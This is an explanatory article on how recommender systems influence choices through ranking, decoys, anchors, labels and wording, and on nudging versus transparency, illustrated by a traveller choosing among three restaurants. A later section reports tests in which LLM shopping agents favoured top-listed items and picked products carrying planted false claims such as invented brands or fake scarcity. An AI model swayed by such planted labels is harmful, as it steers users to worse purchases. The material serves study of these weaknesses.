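# Nudging and transparent communication as protections against decision biases in recommender systems

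## Recommenders, nudges and transparency: the basic ideas

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks options for a user, usually from data on past behaviour. Such systems pick the songs in a streaming playlist, the products on a shop's front page and the posts in a social media feed. On map and travel apps, they pick points of interest (POIs), which are places a person may visit, such as restaurants, museums and parks. Unlike a search engine, which answers a typed query, a recommender can suggest things the user didn't ask for. People mostly choose from what they notice, so whoever decides the selection, order and wording of the options has some influence over the choice. This influence sometimes leads people to choices they later regret.

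Researchers have worked on two main protections. One is a form of nudging, which means rearranging the options so that the user's biases do less harm. The other is transparent communication, which means telling the user how the system influences the choice.

### From signals to a ranked list

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that many modern recommenders share. The platform first removes items that break its rules. When a user opens the app, a candidate generator selects a few hundred to a few thousand items that might suit this person at this moment. A ranking model scores each candidate, and the highest-scoring items become the recommendations. Many systems then add a re-ranking step, which compares the items with one another, for instance to stop a single topic or source from filling the list. Finally, the interface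 displays the result with the photos, ratings, labels and text the designers have chosen.

The score is typically a weighted combination of predictions about what the user will do, plus other signals of quality. A toy version for a restaurant app might be:

score = w₁ · P(tap) + w₂ · P(save) + w₃ · P(book) + w₄ · (average rating)

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action, and the operator of the app sets the weights w. Real systems may use dozens or hundreds of signals about the item, the user and the situation. Engineers call this optimising for engagement, which Stray and colleagues define as behaviour in the normal course of use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation is loose, since a tap shows that a photo caught someone's eye but is weak evidence that the dinner would be good. Cognitive biases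 and missing information also make what people do differ from what they prefer. This is one reason some platforms survey a small share of their users and train models to predict how everyone else would have answered.

Newer, generative recommenders use one model to produce the identifiers of recommended items directly, much as a language model produces words. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), these models mostly serve as the candidate stage of the usual chain. OneRec was built to replace the whole chain, but when it showed users its own top picks, time spent in the app rose by only 0.01% over the existing system. The gain was 0.54% when a second model chose among OneRec's 512 candidates. However, *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, 2026) reports a live test at Yandex Music in which a single model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers behind them. Users see little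 difference, since both designs produce a short, ordered selection from a very large catalogue.

### Why every list is a choice architecture

Choice architecture is the way options are presented to a person who is choosing. The term comes from *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008), which brought the idea to a wide public. The book opens with an invented character, Carolyn, who runs the cafeterias of a large school system. By rearranging the food without changing the menus, she can raise or lower the consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent. Her friends suggest that she arrange the food to make the pupils best off, order it at random, copy what the pupils would choose on their own, favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximise profit.

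Carolyn's list of suggestions would also apply, with few changes, to the designer of a restaurant app. A recommender trained on past clicks comes close to the third suggestion, because it tries to give people what they would have picked anyway. Thaler and Sunstein object that what the pupils pick depends on the display, so there is no choice "on their own" to copy. The same objection applies to clicks, because users made them on lists that an earlier version of the system had already put in order.

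Random order doesn't avoid the problem either, because some restaurant still comes first. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that no design is neutral. Weinmann, Schneider and vom Brocke (2016) make the same point about websites and apps in *Digital Nudging*, adding that an interface steers people whether or not its designer meant it to. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) classes recommenders as choice architecture because they control both which options users see and how those options look. In *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, Jesse and Jannach (2020) survey 87 nudging mechanisms and find two of them in any ordinary recommendation list. The list hides options by leaving out most of the catalogue, and it positions the rest by ranking them.

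### What counts as a nudge

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of the way options are presented that predictably changes what people do, while leaving every option open and economic incentives much the same. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. They add that a nudge changes the behaviour of real people even though a perfectly rational agent would ignore it. Nudges work through decision biases, the systematic ways in which the presentation of options, or a mental shortcut, moves a choice away from what the person would prefer on reflection.

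The original definition of a nudge does not require it to benefit the person it moves, though people often think it does. Jesse and Jannach read it that way, and they note that on a strict interpretation much commercial steering would not count as nudging. The requirement of benefit belongs to "libertarian paternalism", the policy programme that the book recommends, which aims to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves" while leaving them free to do otherwise. Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, separates the two ideas. He observes that writers on the subject commonly say supermarkets nudge their customers, but hardly anyone would call a supermarket a libertarian paternalist. On his account, a nudge counts as libertarian paternalism only to the extent that it serves the declared interests of the person nudged.

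Sunstein's later usage is closer to Hansen's. In an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2021), he distinguished good nudges, which improve the chooser's life, from bad ones, which don't. He also described nudges that protect third parties, such as the automatic enrolment of Swiss households in clean-energy programmes. He and Thaler now call some bad nudges "sludge". UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that lets readers subscribe with one click but cancel only by telephone, during limited hours.

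Much commercial steering does not benefit the customer, whichever definition one prefers. Weinmann and colleagues cite low-cost European airlines whose booking pages push customers towards extras they do not need. The wider definition is more practical for recommender systems because the same move, such as placing one restaurant first, can serve the diner or the platform, and nobody can tell which from the screen. A protective nudge is then one meant to counter a bias for the user's benefit, and a covert nudge is one shown to the user without any disclosure.

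Weinmann and colleagues define digital nudging as "the use of user-interface design elements to guide people's behavior" in digital settings where people make choices. That definition covers buttons, defaults and layout. Meske and Potthoff, whose version Jesse and Jannach quote, extend it to the form and content of information, which is useful now that language models write the sentence that recommends a place. Meske and Potthoff also insist on freedom of choice, which makes recommenders a borderline case, because a system that filters a restaurant out of the list entirely has arguably removed an option. The removal looks more like a nudge if the user can still find the place through the search box in a few seconds, but it is hard to call it one if the app is the only practical way to find the place.

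### Why places are different from films and songs

Travellers spend much of the time and money a recommendation involves before they learn whether it was good. A listener can skip a disliked song after ten seconds, but a diner who dislikes a recommended restaurant has already crossed the city and used up the evening.

*Point of Interest Recommendation* (Bellogín, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) bases its critique of the field on this difference. Tourists put time, money and effort into finding, choosing and visiting places, so a poor recommendation does more damage than in music or video. The value of a visit is also hard to predict. A restaurant or a river valley appeals as much through its atmosphere and story as through anything an app can list, and what visitors want changes with the weather, the company and how tired everyone is. The paper cites a survey by Hofschen and colleagues that compared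 what people expected of a place with how they experienced it, and found that the two often led to different patterns of preference.

In a second paper, *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory*, Bellogín, Dietz and colleagues (2026) point out that a travel recommender rarely has enough of a user's history to infer what that user likes. A music streaming service may have years of data on someone, while a restaurant app has none when that person first uses it on a trip to Lisbon. Even when a recommender has some history, it may not cover the user's current situation.

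The shared data are also sparse. Density is the share of all possible user-item pairs for which a record exists. Bellogín and colleagues give densities of slightly more than 1.5% for the Netflix dataset and 0.5% for MovieLens, two standard collections of film ratings, but only 0.003% for Foursquare and 0.005% for Gowalla, where people "check in" at places they visit. Check-ins are voluntary, many come from residents in their home city, and each shows only that someone went to a place, not whether they enjoyed it. Bellogín and colleagues know of no public dataset for recommending places that was collected and released after the COVID-19 pandemic.

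With so little information, systems recommend what is popular overall. Experiments are also limited, because user studies of place recommendation typically involve 100 to 200 people who pick places on a screen and never travel to them or pay for them. Most of the evidence therefore leaves out the travel and expense that make these choices special.

Citing market research, Bellogín and colleagues write that simple generative AI applications are becoming the main way people start planning a trip. A chat assistant often names a few places in prose, with reasons. This is still a choice architecture, but with fewer options and more persuasive text about each one.

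### One free evening

A traveller has one free evening in an unfamiliar city, and an app offers three restaurants. Enjoyment and the burden of getting there (time, fare and fatigue) are measured in points on the same scale.

| Restaurant | Average rating | Travel time | Enjoyment | Travel cost | Enjoyment minus travel cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (famous) | 4.7 | 40 minutes | 10 | 7 | 3 |
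| B | 4.4 | 10 minutes | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 4.5 | 45 minutes | 7 | 8 | −1 |

The app has no access to this traveller's enjoyment figures. It has the ratings, which average other people's tastes and only approximate this traveller's. For example, C has a higher rating than B, but this traveller would enjoy B more. Sorting by rating gives the order A, C, B, which puts B last even though it is the best choice for the evening.

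Regret here is the difference between what the best available option would have given the user and what the chosen one gave. A traveller who chooses restaurant A has a good dinner but gets 3 points less than B offered. Restaurant C has a lower rating than A and is farther away, but it is worse than B only on distance. An option that is clearly worse than one alternative but not another is called a decoy. Even if nobody chooses the decoy, its presence can lead more people to choose the alternative that is clearly better than it.

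### What a system can be open about

"Transparency" can refer to at least four different things, and a system may be open about one of them and closed about the rest.

- **Existence.** The user learns that an influence is at work at all, for instance that the order of the restaurants is the app's own choice.
- **Purpose.** The user learns what the influence is for: a better evening, a higher commission, fewer people in a crowded old town.
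- **Mechanism.** The user learns how it works, for example that the app ranks by rating and ignores travel time.
- **Source.** The user learns who is behind it, whether the platform itself, a restaurant that paid for its position or the city's tourist office.

Transparent communication in the full sense means telling the user that the system influences the choice, and how, to what end and for whom it does so. Two narrower kinds of message, disclosures and explanations, are more common. A disclosure, such as the word "sponsored", reveals a single nudge, ranking rule or commercial interest. An explanation gives the system's reason for recommending an item, such as "because you like seafood". That reason can be true even if the explanation omits a commission earned on the recommendation.

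Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues (2015), in *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems*, treat explanation as a way to keep the chooser "in the loop". A user who knows how the system arrived at a recommendation can follow it, keep part of the reasoning and depart from the rest, or reject it. Jameson and colleagues assume, as an idealisation, that the system's main goal is to help people make choices they will be satisfied with in the end, but acknowledge that designers sometimes want people to accept the recommendation for other reasons.

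Communication can also do more than explain a single list. A boost is an intervention that improves a person's own ability to decide instead of steering the result. In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2024) hold that a boost's objective must be transparent to the person, who can then choose whether to adopt it. For the traveller, a boost might teach the habit of checking the journey time before the star rating.

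Three more ideas are central to disputes about all these methods. Paternalism is influencing people for their own good when they haven't asked for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it more strictly, requiring that the act interfere with the person's liberty or autonomy. Autonomy is deciding for one's own reasons, with control over what influences the decision. Reactance is resistance to an influence that a person feels as a threat to their freedom. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* defines it as the motivational state of someone whose freedom is under threat.

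The app could protect the traveller with a nudge, such as moving B to the top, printing the journey time in large type or dropping C from the list. Or it could leave the list unchanged and tell the traveller that the order follows ratings, that ratings don't account for the journey, and that the platform earns more when people book A. The question is whether the system should arrange the choice for the user's benefit or tell the user how the arrangement works and, if it does both, whether the nudge still works once the user knows about it.

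## How ranking, decoys, anchors and wording change what people choose

The app sorted the three restaurants by rating, which put B last. That position alone loses B customers, including some who would have liked it best, because people rarely look at every option on a list. Decoys, displayed ratings and persuasive labels can also change what people choose, but less predictably than order does.

### Position on the list

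Researchers often describe clicks on a ranked list with the examination model, which splits a click into two steps:

P(click) = P(examined at this rank) × P(attractive)

The chance that a user taps an item depends on two factors. Examination is the chance that the user looks at the item at a given rank, and attractiveness is the chance that a user who has looked at it finds it appealing enough to tap. In the simplest version of this model, examination depends only on the rank and attractiveness only on the item.

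Suppose every user looks at the first result and half of them look at the second. Of the users who look at restaurant A, 30% tap on it, compared with 40% for restaurant B.

| Order | Click rate for A | Click rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| B first, A second | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 |

Swapping the order reverses which restaurant gets more clicks, although nobody's taste has changed. An engineer who saw only the first row might conclude that people prefer A. If the engineer knew that half of users never look at the second rank, they could divide B's 0.20 by 0.5 to recover the true figure of 0.4. But they can rarely estimate that share from ordinary click records, because platforms put the items they expect people to like at the top, so a high click rate there reflects both the position and the quality of the item.

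Shuffling a list separates the effect of an item's position from the appeal of the item itself. Expedia, the travel booking site, released a dataset of 166,036 hotel searches made from November 2012 to June 2013, and it had shuffled the results for about a third of them. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) compared click rates by position in the shuffled results. Hotels in the first five positions had a click rate about 6.2 percentage points higher than hotels in position 21 or below. The advantage shrank to 2.7 points for positions 6 to 10 and to 0.8 points for positions 16 to 20.

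Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, used the same data to calculate the effect of a typical move up the list. Moving a hotel from the middle to the top of a list of 26 adds 1.82 percentage points to its click rate, about 40% of the average rate of 4.39%. It also adds 0.104 percentage points to the chance of a booking, about 38% of the average. These effects are large given that only the hotel's position changes, not its price or description.

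Travellers who clicked on a hotel in the shuffled list were about equally likely to book it whatever its position. In the lists ordered by Expedia's algorithm, hotels near the top got more clicks and also more bookings per click. Ursu attributes this difference to the algorithm, which had already moved more suitable hotels up. A study of only the algorithm's lists would therefore have overestimated the effect of position itself.

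People might click near the top because scrolling takes effort, because they assume the site puts the best hotels first, or because they enjoy a hotel more when they find it at the top. The constant booking rate counts against the third explanation. To separate the other two, Ursu used Expedia's "opaque offers", which advertise an unnamed hotel at a discount and often filled positions 5, 11, 17 and 23. An offer in position 5 moves the fifth-ranked hotel down to sixth place on the screen without changing its rank, so travellers have no reason to think worse of it. They still clicked on it less often, which points to effort. The result fits the examination model well, since position changed which hotels people looked at but not how they judged them. Expectations could still matter more on a list that the platform labels "recommended for you".

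Ursu also expressed the position effect in dollars by estimating how travellers trade effort against price. The estimated average effect was $2.64 in the dissertation and $1.92 in the later journal version of *The Power of Rankings*. Earlier estimates, from lists that were not in random order, were as high as $35.

The Expedia data include only searches in which someone clicked on at least one hotel, and Expedia deliberately oversampled searches that ended in a booking. This selection distorts comparisons between positions less than it distorts the absolute rates. The searches are also more than a decade old, and a phone screen shows fewer hotels at once than a desktop monitor.

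Greminger found that a top position helps cheap hotels and hotels with generally appealing features the most. Each place up the list added 0.19 percentage points to the click rate of a hotel at the 10th percentile of price, but less than 0.07 for one at the 90th. Because an expensive hotel that few people want stays hard to sell even in first place, there is a limit to how far a platform can profit from pushing poor options, at least when it earns a percentage of each sale. In Greminger's simulations, even the ranking designed to maximise the platform's revenue left travellers better off than a random order or Expedia's own ranking. However, the simulations leave out sponsored positions, and their measure of what is good for travellers is based on clicks and bookings, with no data on how the stays turned out.

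The advantage of being listed first also varies with the list. Ert and Fleischer (2016), in *Mere Position Effect in Booking Hotels Online*, found in an experiment that people chose hotels at the top and bottom more often than those in the middle. Schedl, Lesota and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem*, describe the same pattern in recommended science stories, where coming first was a much larger advantage than coming last. So on a list of three restaurants, people may choose the middle one less often than the last.

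Beyond rank within a single column, the placement of one item can change what people choose elsewhere on the page, even if they don't click on that item. Google once showed its Flight Search box prominently to some users but not to others who had made similar searches. According to *Design of Search Engine Services* (2013), the box increased clicks on paid listings by more than half and reduced clicks on unpaid results by about the same amount. Users who chose results by their appearance and position tended to click on the box, while those who chose by relevance shifted towards the advertisements.

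### Decoys

A decoy acts at a later stage, when people compare the options they have noticed. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A decoy is *asymmetrically* dominated, meaning that one rival, called the target, dominates it and another, called the competitor, does not.

Restaurant A beats C on both rating and travel time, while B beats C only on travel time, so C is a decoy for A. If the decoy works, it draws the traveller towards A, a dinner worth 3 points, and away from B, which is worth 6. This can happen without anyone at the app planning it, because sorting by rating put A and C next to each other.

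The decoy effect interests theorists because it breaks regularity, a basic rule of rational choice. Under this rule, adding an option to a menu should never make an existing option more popular. Suppose an app offers only A and B, and 50 of 100 travellers choose each. The app then adds C, which is worse than A in every way, and 55 choose A, 42 choose B and 3 choose C.

A decoy can also have a weaker effect. With C on the list, the split might be 50 for A, 45 for B and 5 for C, so A gains ground relative to B without gaining any customers. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that decoys reliably produce this relative shift but have only a weak effect on the target's absolute share. An older meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found that decoys typically raised the absolute share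 only when the target was the higher-quality brand. By that pattern, C would help the highly rated A more than a similar decoy would help B. However, the pattern was reversed in one of the two populations in the same paper's experiment.

There are two main kinds of explanation. In the first, the decoy changes how much weight people give to each attribute. Before C appears, A's 40-minute journey is the longest on the list. C's 45-minute journey widens the range, so A's is no longer the worst. In the second, the decoy supplies an easy reason to choose A. Comparing A with B means weighing half an hour of travel against 0.3 of a rating point, which is difficult, but it is easy to see and justify that A is better than C on everything. Either way, the traveller has to notice that A dominates C, and a strong prior preference weakens the effect.

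Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where participants typically choose among three options described by two numbers. *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2022) tested the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect, on a working flight comparison site. The site normally highlighted the cheapest and the fastest itineraries above its results. For some users, the researchers also highlighted a decoy, a real flight from the results that one of those two dominated. For example, the decoy might be slower than the cheapest flight and no less expensive, but still cheaper than the fastest.

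The experiment covered 146,851 searches by about 44,000 users in 2019, and the decoy made no detectable difference. With or without the decoy, about 17% of users selected at least one flight, and about 5% selected one of the two original recommendations. About 2% chose the itinerary the decoy was meant to promote (the target), and about 2% chose the other (the competitor). The researchers calculated that the data favoured "no effect" by roughly 39 to 1. They then split the searches twelve ways, by factors such as price, device and length of the list. The decoy seemed to help only on trips more than 28 days away, where 2.26% of users chose the target and 1.72% the competitor, but one positive result in twelve is about what chance would produce.

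Several features of the site could explain the failure. Users saw dozens of itineraries, cared about airlines and departure times as well as price and duration, and could easily leave for another site. The decoy was also already in the results, so the experiment only made it more visible. A restaurant app has most of these features too. The researchers counted clicks through to a seller, not bookings, but an effect large enough to matter commercially should have shown up in the clicks.

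Earlier failures to produce the attraction effect make this null result more credible. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014), Yang and Lynn tried to produce it 91 times across 23 product classes, and only 11 attempts worked reliably. The effect was much smaller when options were described in meaningful words or shown in pictures than when they were described by numbers alone. This matters for places, which apps present largely through photographs and reviews. However, the evidence on pictures is mixed, as Rafai and colleagues also cite work in which pictures strengthened the effect.

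The best evidence that decoys can work in a real market comes from diamonds, which buyers compare by a few standard measures. In *Profiting from the Decoy Effect*, Wu and Cosguner studied a large online jeweller and estimated that shoppers detected a decoy and the diamond that dominated it only 11% to 25% of the time. When they detected the pair, the dominant diamond sold better. The business school UBC Sauder reports that the effect raised the jeweller's gross profit by 14.3%. As in the examination model, a decoy can affect a shopper's choice only if the shopper notices it.

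Layout affects whether people see a decoy. In *Decoy Effect of Recommendation Systems on Real E-commerce Websites*, Mo, Matsumoto and colleagues asked 27 students to shop for a computer monitor on two Amazon sites and on JD.com, a Chinese retailer. Consecutive clicks fell in the same row 11% to 14% of the time, compared with the 2% to 3% expected from random clicks over three pages. Some of that gap arises because people finish one page before opening the next. After allowing for this, same-row clicks were still at least 1.55 times as common as chance would predict. A decoy restaurant directly beside its target is therefore more of a risk than the same restaurant two screens down.

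Users expect recommendations to be good, which complicates the effect of decoys. Mousavi, Bockstedt and Adamopoulos (2021), in *Personalization and the Decoy Effect*, experimented with a real film recommender and found that a decoy made personalised recommendations less effective but did not harm non-personalised ones. In the fuller study, *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, a decoy increased demand for the target when recommendations were non-personalised, as the classic theory predicts, but reduced it when they were personalised. The proposed reason is that an obviously inferior item in a list "for you" makes the system look unreliable. If so, a personalised app that uses decoys may put users off the restaurant it is trying to promote.

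On this evidence, a designer worried about regret should look at the order of the list first. Moving an item to the top changed clicks by about 40% on a real hotel site, while a highlighted decoy had no measurable effect on a real flight site. Decoys deserve more attention when a few options appear side by side and differ on two or three visible numbers, as in a map app that compares three restaurants by rating and distance.

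### Anchors

Many recommenders show a number next to each item, such as its average rating or a prediction of how much the user will like it. The number is meant to inform people's judgement, but it can also act as an anchor, a first value that pulls later judgements towards it.

Researchers usually test for anchoring by showing people an artificial rating for an item, asking for their own rating and checking whether it follows the one shown. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues asked in the title of a 2013 paper whether recommender systems "manipulate consumer preferences" in this way. As Schedl and colleagues summarise the finding, people who see a rating first give one closer to it than they otherwise would.

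A made-up case shows the consequences. Suppose that a diner would privately give restaurant A a 3.5, and that the reported rating is 80% the diner's own opinion and 20% the number on the screen. With 4.7 on display, the diner reports:

0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 4.7 = 3.74

The system then learns from the higher rating of 3.74, even though the dinner was no better, and the next visitor sees an average that includes it. An inflated score is therefore corrected more slowly than it would be if people rated without seeing it. If the score is the platform's own prediction, it can also make the system appear more accurate than it is, because users' ratings move towards the prediction they are supposed to check.

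According to Rafai and colleagues, later work by Adomavicius and colleagues found that recommendations changed how much people were willing to pay for digital songs. This is harder to attribute to carelessness than a changed rating, since someone might type 4 instead of 3 out of politeness or laziness and still choose as before. However, a song costs little and a listener can sample it first. A traveller can't sample a dinner, so they have less private information with which to resist the number on the screen.

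Prices can anchor too. Schedl and colleagues describe sellers who show an expensive item first so that later ones seem cheap even when they are overpriced. In a restaurant list, a first entry at €150 a head could make an €80 dinner seem reasonable to someone who had planned to spend €40.

### Scarcity, badges, counts and pre-selected options

Many booking pages add short cues to the items. "Only 2 tables left" suggests that waiting is risky. A badge such as Amazon's Choice shows that the platform endorses an option, and a count such as "4,812 reviews" shows that many others have visited. A pre-selected option, or default, is the one a user gets by doing nothing.

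Unlike decoys, these cues are ones a sensible person might well act on. It is useful to know that a restaurant really has only two tables left at eight o'clock, and a place that thousands of people have reviewed is less likely to be a total surprise. The bias is giving the cue too much weight or letting it replace a comparison. A's large review count does not reflect the 40-minute journey, which matters to the traveller with one free evening.

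Schedl and colleagues cite evidence that social cues influence behaviour, with people more likely to click on an item when they can see that many others have done so. As with rank, the size of such an effect is hard to measure on a live platform, because items with many reviews usually differ in other ways from those with few. Without an experiment that varies the review count, it is hard to tell whether people choose a restaurant because it is popular or because it is good.

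Unavailable options can also influence choice. In a crowdfunding study that Rafai and colleagues cite, cheap "early bird" offers that had already sold out affected which of the remaining offers people chose. A booking page that keeps showing fully booked restaurants may have a similar effect. Visitors see that other people wanted these places, and they may feel some urgency when choosing among the rest.

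Defaults work partly because keeping the selected option takes no action. Users also take them as implied advice, and some never notice that there was a choice to make. A travel app, for example, might include a restaurant booking in an itinerary by default. The traveller can remove it with one tap, but has to think of doing so. Defaults can be stronger than rank because a user who does nothing accepts the default, but still has to choose something from a ranked list.

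### Chat assistants that name a few places

A chat assistant combines many of these influences. Someone who asks for dinner suggestions may get three names in two sentences, with no second page of results. Under the examination model, the user has zero chance of examining a restaurant that the assistant leaves out, so its attractiveness makes no difference. The user could still find it by other means, but would first have to suspect that something was missing.

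Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, measured how selective these answers are. They asked six language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five categories, including boat cruises. Each model answered each request 40 times, which gave 240 lists per category. The researchers had already listed the main competitors from market data, so they could count the brands that never came up.

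Five cruise lines (Royal Caribbean, Carnival, Viking, Norwegian and Princess) appeared in all 240 lists, while Virgin Voyages and Regent Seven Seas appeared in none. Disney Cruise Line almost never appeared, although it is better known than Viking by the study's measure. Across all five categories, brand awareness explained little about how prominently the models placed a brand. The best predictor was how often people searched for the brand on Google, although the study can't show that searches cause recommendations.

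Some of the missing brands appeared more often when requests included more about the user. The researchers wrote 20 realistic requests for a cordless drill, with details such as budget and experience. Craftsman, which had never appeared before, was in 35.4% of the resulting lists. With similar requests for hiking jackets, the clothing brand L.L.Bean appeared in only 5.4% of lists. When the researchers used phrases from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% for Craftsman and 88.5% for L.L.Bean. The models evidently had information about both brands but seldom used it to answer ordinary requests. Similarly, a visitor to Lisbon who asks for "a good restaurant" may get a standard set of names, and adding "no more than fifteen minutes on foot, and quiet" may change the list.

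Malthouse and colleagues switched off web search and sent each request without any conversation history. Consumer assistants often search the web and may use earlier chats, so their lists could be more varied. The study also recorded only which brands the models listed, not whether people would have bought them.

The assistant's wording can also influence what people choose. It could tell the traveller that "A is the city's best-known restaurant and has the highest rating of the three", or that "B is ten minutes away and has nearly the same rating as A". Both statements are accurate, but they would probably send people to different restaurants because one leads with rating and the other with distance. Rafai and colleagues cite two studies of ordinary shopping that suggest why. In one, online reviews changed how much weight people gave to a product's attributes. In the other, hiding some attributes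 of recommended products made people more inclined to buy on impulse. A short recommendation in prose has to leave out most attributes, and nothing in it will look wrong if the journey time is missing. Companies may also pay for a place in the answer, which gives them an interest in what it leaves out.

The assistant's own picks can also depend on presentation. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) reviews tests of AI shopping agents, language models that choose products for people. In a benchmark called ACES, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 selected products from the top half of the listings 77% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed similar patterns. The bias persisted when the agents received plain text instead of a web page, so visual layout can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Magentic Marketplace, agents favoured the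 first proposal they received so strongly that replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The result is still striking, because the main explanation for people's position bias, which Ursu traced to the effort of scrolling, should not apply to a model that has received the complete list.

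Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested whether labels can mislead models in the same way. In their shopping task, one product met all of the user's requirements and each of the others missed exactly one. They then added a false claim to an inferior product, such as that it came from an invented "super brand", had sold more than 10,000 units in the past month, or was the last one in stock. They kept the gap in quality small because a capable model would choose correctly despite the labels if the gap were large, but without any gap there would be no correct choice. Models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro frequently chose the product with the false claim, even though they could identify the better one when no claims were added.

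Affonso used a simulation to estimate what such biases might cost consumers. Six sellers offer products of different quality through a platform, and an AI agent buys for the consumer. The agent scores each product as:

perceived value = α × quality − β × price + bias

The agent scores each product and is more likely to buy those with higher scores. A bias term adds points for a high position, a badge, a persuasive description or a helpful decoy. The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error what earns them the most. Consumer surplus (quality minus price) was 37.1% lower than in a market that ranked products by quality and where no seller embellished its descriptions. The loss was 29.4% with only position bias switched on and essentially zero with only decoys.

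The order of importance of these influences agrees with the evidence on people, but the simulation isn't independent confirmation. Affonso set the position effect at 8 to 10 times the variation in quality and price, to match the ACES results, so position was bound to matter a great deal. The result on sellers' embellished descriptions depends less on that choice. These descriptions did consumers no harm on average when the platform gave quality at least some weight in its ranking, because better sellers could afford more of them. They became harmful when the platform ranked products purely by what sellers paid.

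Affonso also argues that AI agents are easier to manipulate than people, because a trick that works on one shopper fails on another, while a single model applies the same bias to millions of purchases. The lists that Malthouse and colleagues collected partly support this. The answers varied between runs, but some restaurant brands were missing from all 240 lists.

Delegating a choice can also hide what influenced it. If the traveller asks an assistant to pick from the app's results, the assistant receives A, C and B in that order and may favour A because it came first. The traveller then gets one recommendation, with reasons about food and atmosphere, but doesn't see the list whose order may have affected it.

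## How a followed recommendation becomes a regretted choice

Suppose the traveller takes the advice and goes to restaurant A. The app logs a tap, a booking and perhaps a phone location that confirms the visit, all of which indicate that the recommendation worked. The traveller may have enjoyed the dinner, but restaurant B would have been worth 3 points more. The app's records don't show this difference, and the app will use those records to choose its next recommendations.

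### What a click leaves out

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, and call the result revealed preferences. Morewedge (2024), in *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short*, contrasts these with normative preferences, which reflect a person's true goals and values. In Morewedge's example, a new food app offering personalized meals suggests pizza on Monday, a burger on Tuesday and fried chicken on Wednesday, because the user has often ordered them. The app's data are accurate, but few people would plan their week's meals this way.

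Revealed preferences differ from normative preferences when people are in a hurry and rely on habit or take whatever the system offers first. They also differ when people give in to what appeals at the moment. Morewedge notes that Netflix users save *Planet Earth* to their watch lists and then binge on *Bridgerton*.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models each item as having two values for a given user. Enrichment is the benefit the user gets from consuming the item, and temptation is the item's pull on the choice regardless of that benefit. Users choose by a weighted mix of the two. Suppose a restaurant with spectacular photos has an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 9, while a plainer one has 7 and 3. With equal weights, the first restaurant scores 6.5 and the second 5, so the user picks the first even though its enrichment is 3 points lower. Anyone who saw only the choice would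 conclude that the user prefers the first restaurant.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how much extra viewing Netflix's recommendations generate, but makes no precise claims about whether viewers are better off, because the same choices could have different causes, with different implications for their welfare.

For *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran two surveys about clicks that end in disappointment. They recruited through CSDN, a large Chinese community of software developers, and got 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the second survey, 59% said they felt frustrated or annoyed, or felt they had wasted their time, when they spent a while on a recommended item and then realised they weren't interested. 70% said they would eventually stop using the platform if this kept happening. Developers are not typical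 users, and what people say they would do often differs from what they do. But Zou and colleagues also ran a live test on a video platform, where they stopped treating such clicks as signs of full interest when training the recommender. The share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%. That is a useful gain for a large platform, although people also return to apps out of habit.

*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu et al., 2024) measured regret closer to the moment. For a week, 17 Android users let their phones take a screenshot every five seconds, and at the end of each day they rated how much they regretted each session. On social media, they regretted viewing algorithmically recommended content and comments the most. When they opened an app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, and regretted those sessions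 slightly more. The study can't show that recommendations caused the regret, because it had so few participants and didn't test what happened when recommendations were switched off. Participants also regretted aimless phone use in general, and people without an aim may be more likely to scroll through a feed.

Reported regret differs from the 3-point gap between A and B. As Guo and colleagues explain, people can regret an outcome or the way they reached a decision, and both kinds of regret involve imagining that another choice would have gone better. A diner who has never heard of restaurant B may leave restaurant A content. Surveys can therefore miss much of the loss from a poor recommendation, especially in an unfamiliar city, where visitors have little to compare the restaurant with.

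### How the mistake gets into the next list

The earlier click example, in which half of users never look at the second result, shows how an app can keep ranking the less preferred restaurant first. If 1,000 people see a list with A on top, A gets 300 taps and B gets 200. A system that ranks by taps will keep A on top for the next 1,000 people, with the same result. After ten rounds, A leads by 3,000 taps to 2,000, which looks like strong evidence that users prefer A, even though people who see both restaurants tap B more often. If the app had started with B on top, B would have led by 400 to 150 after the first round and stayed on top.

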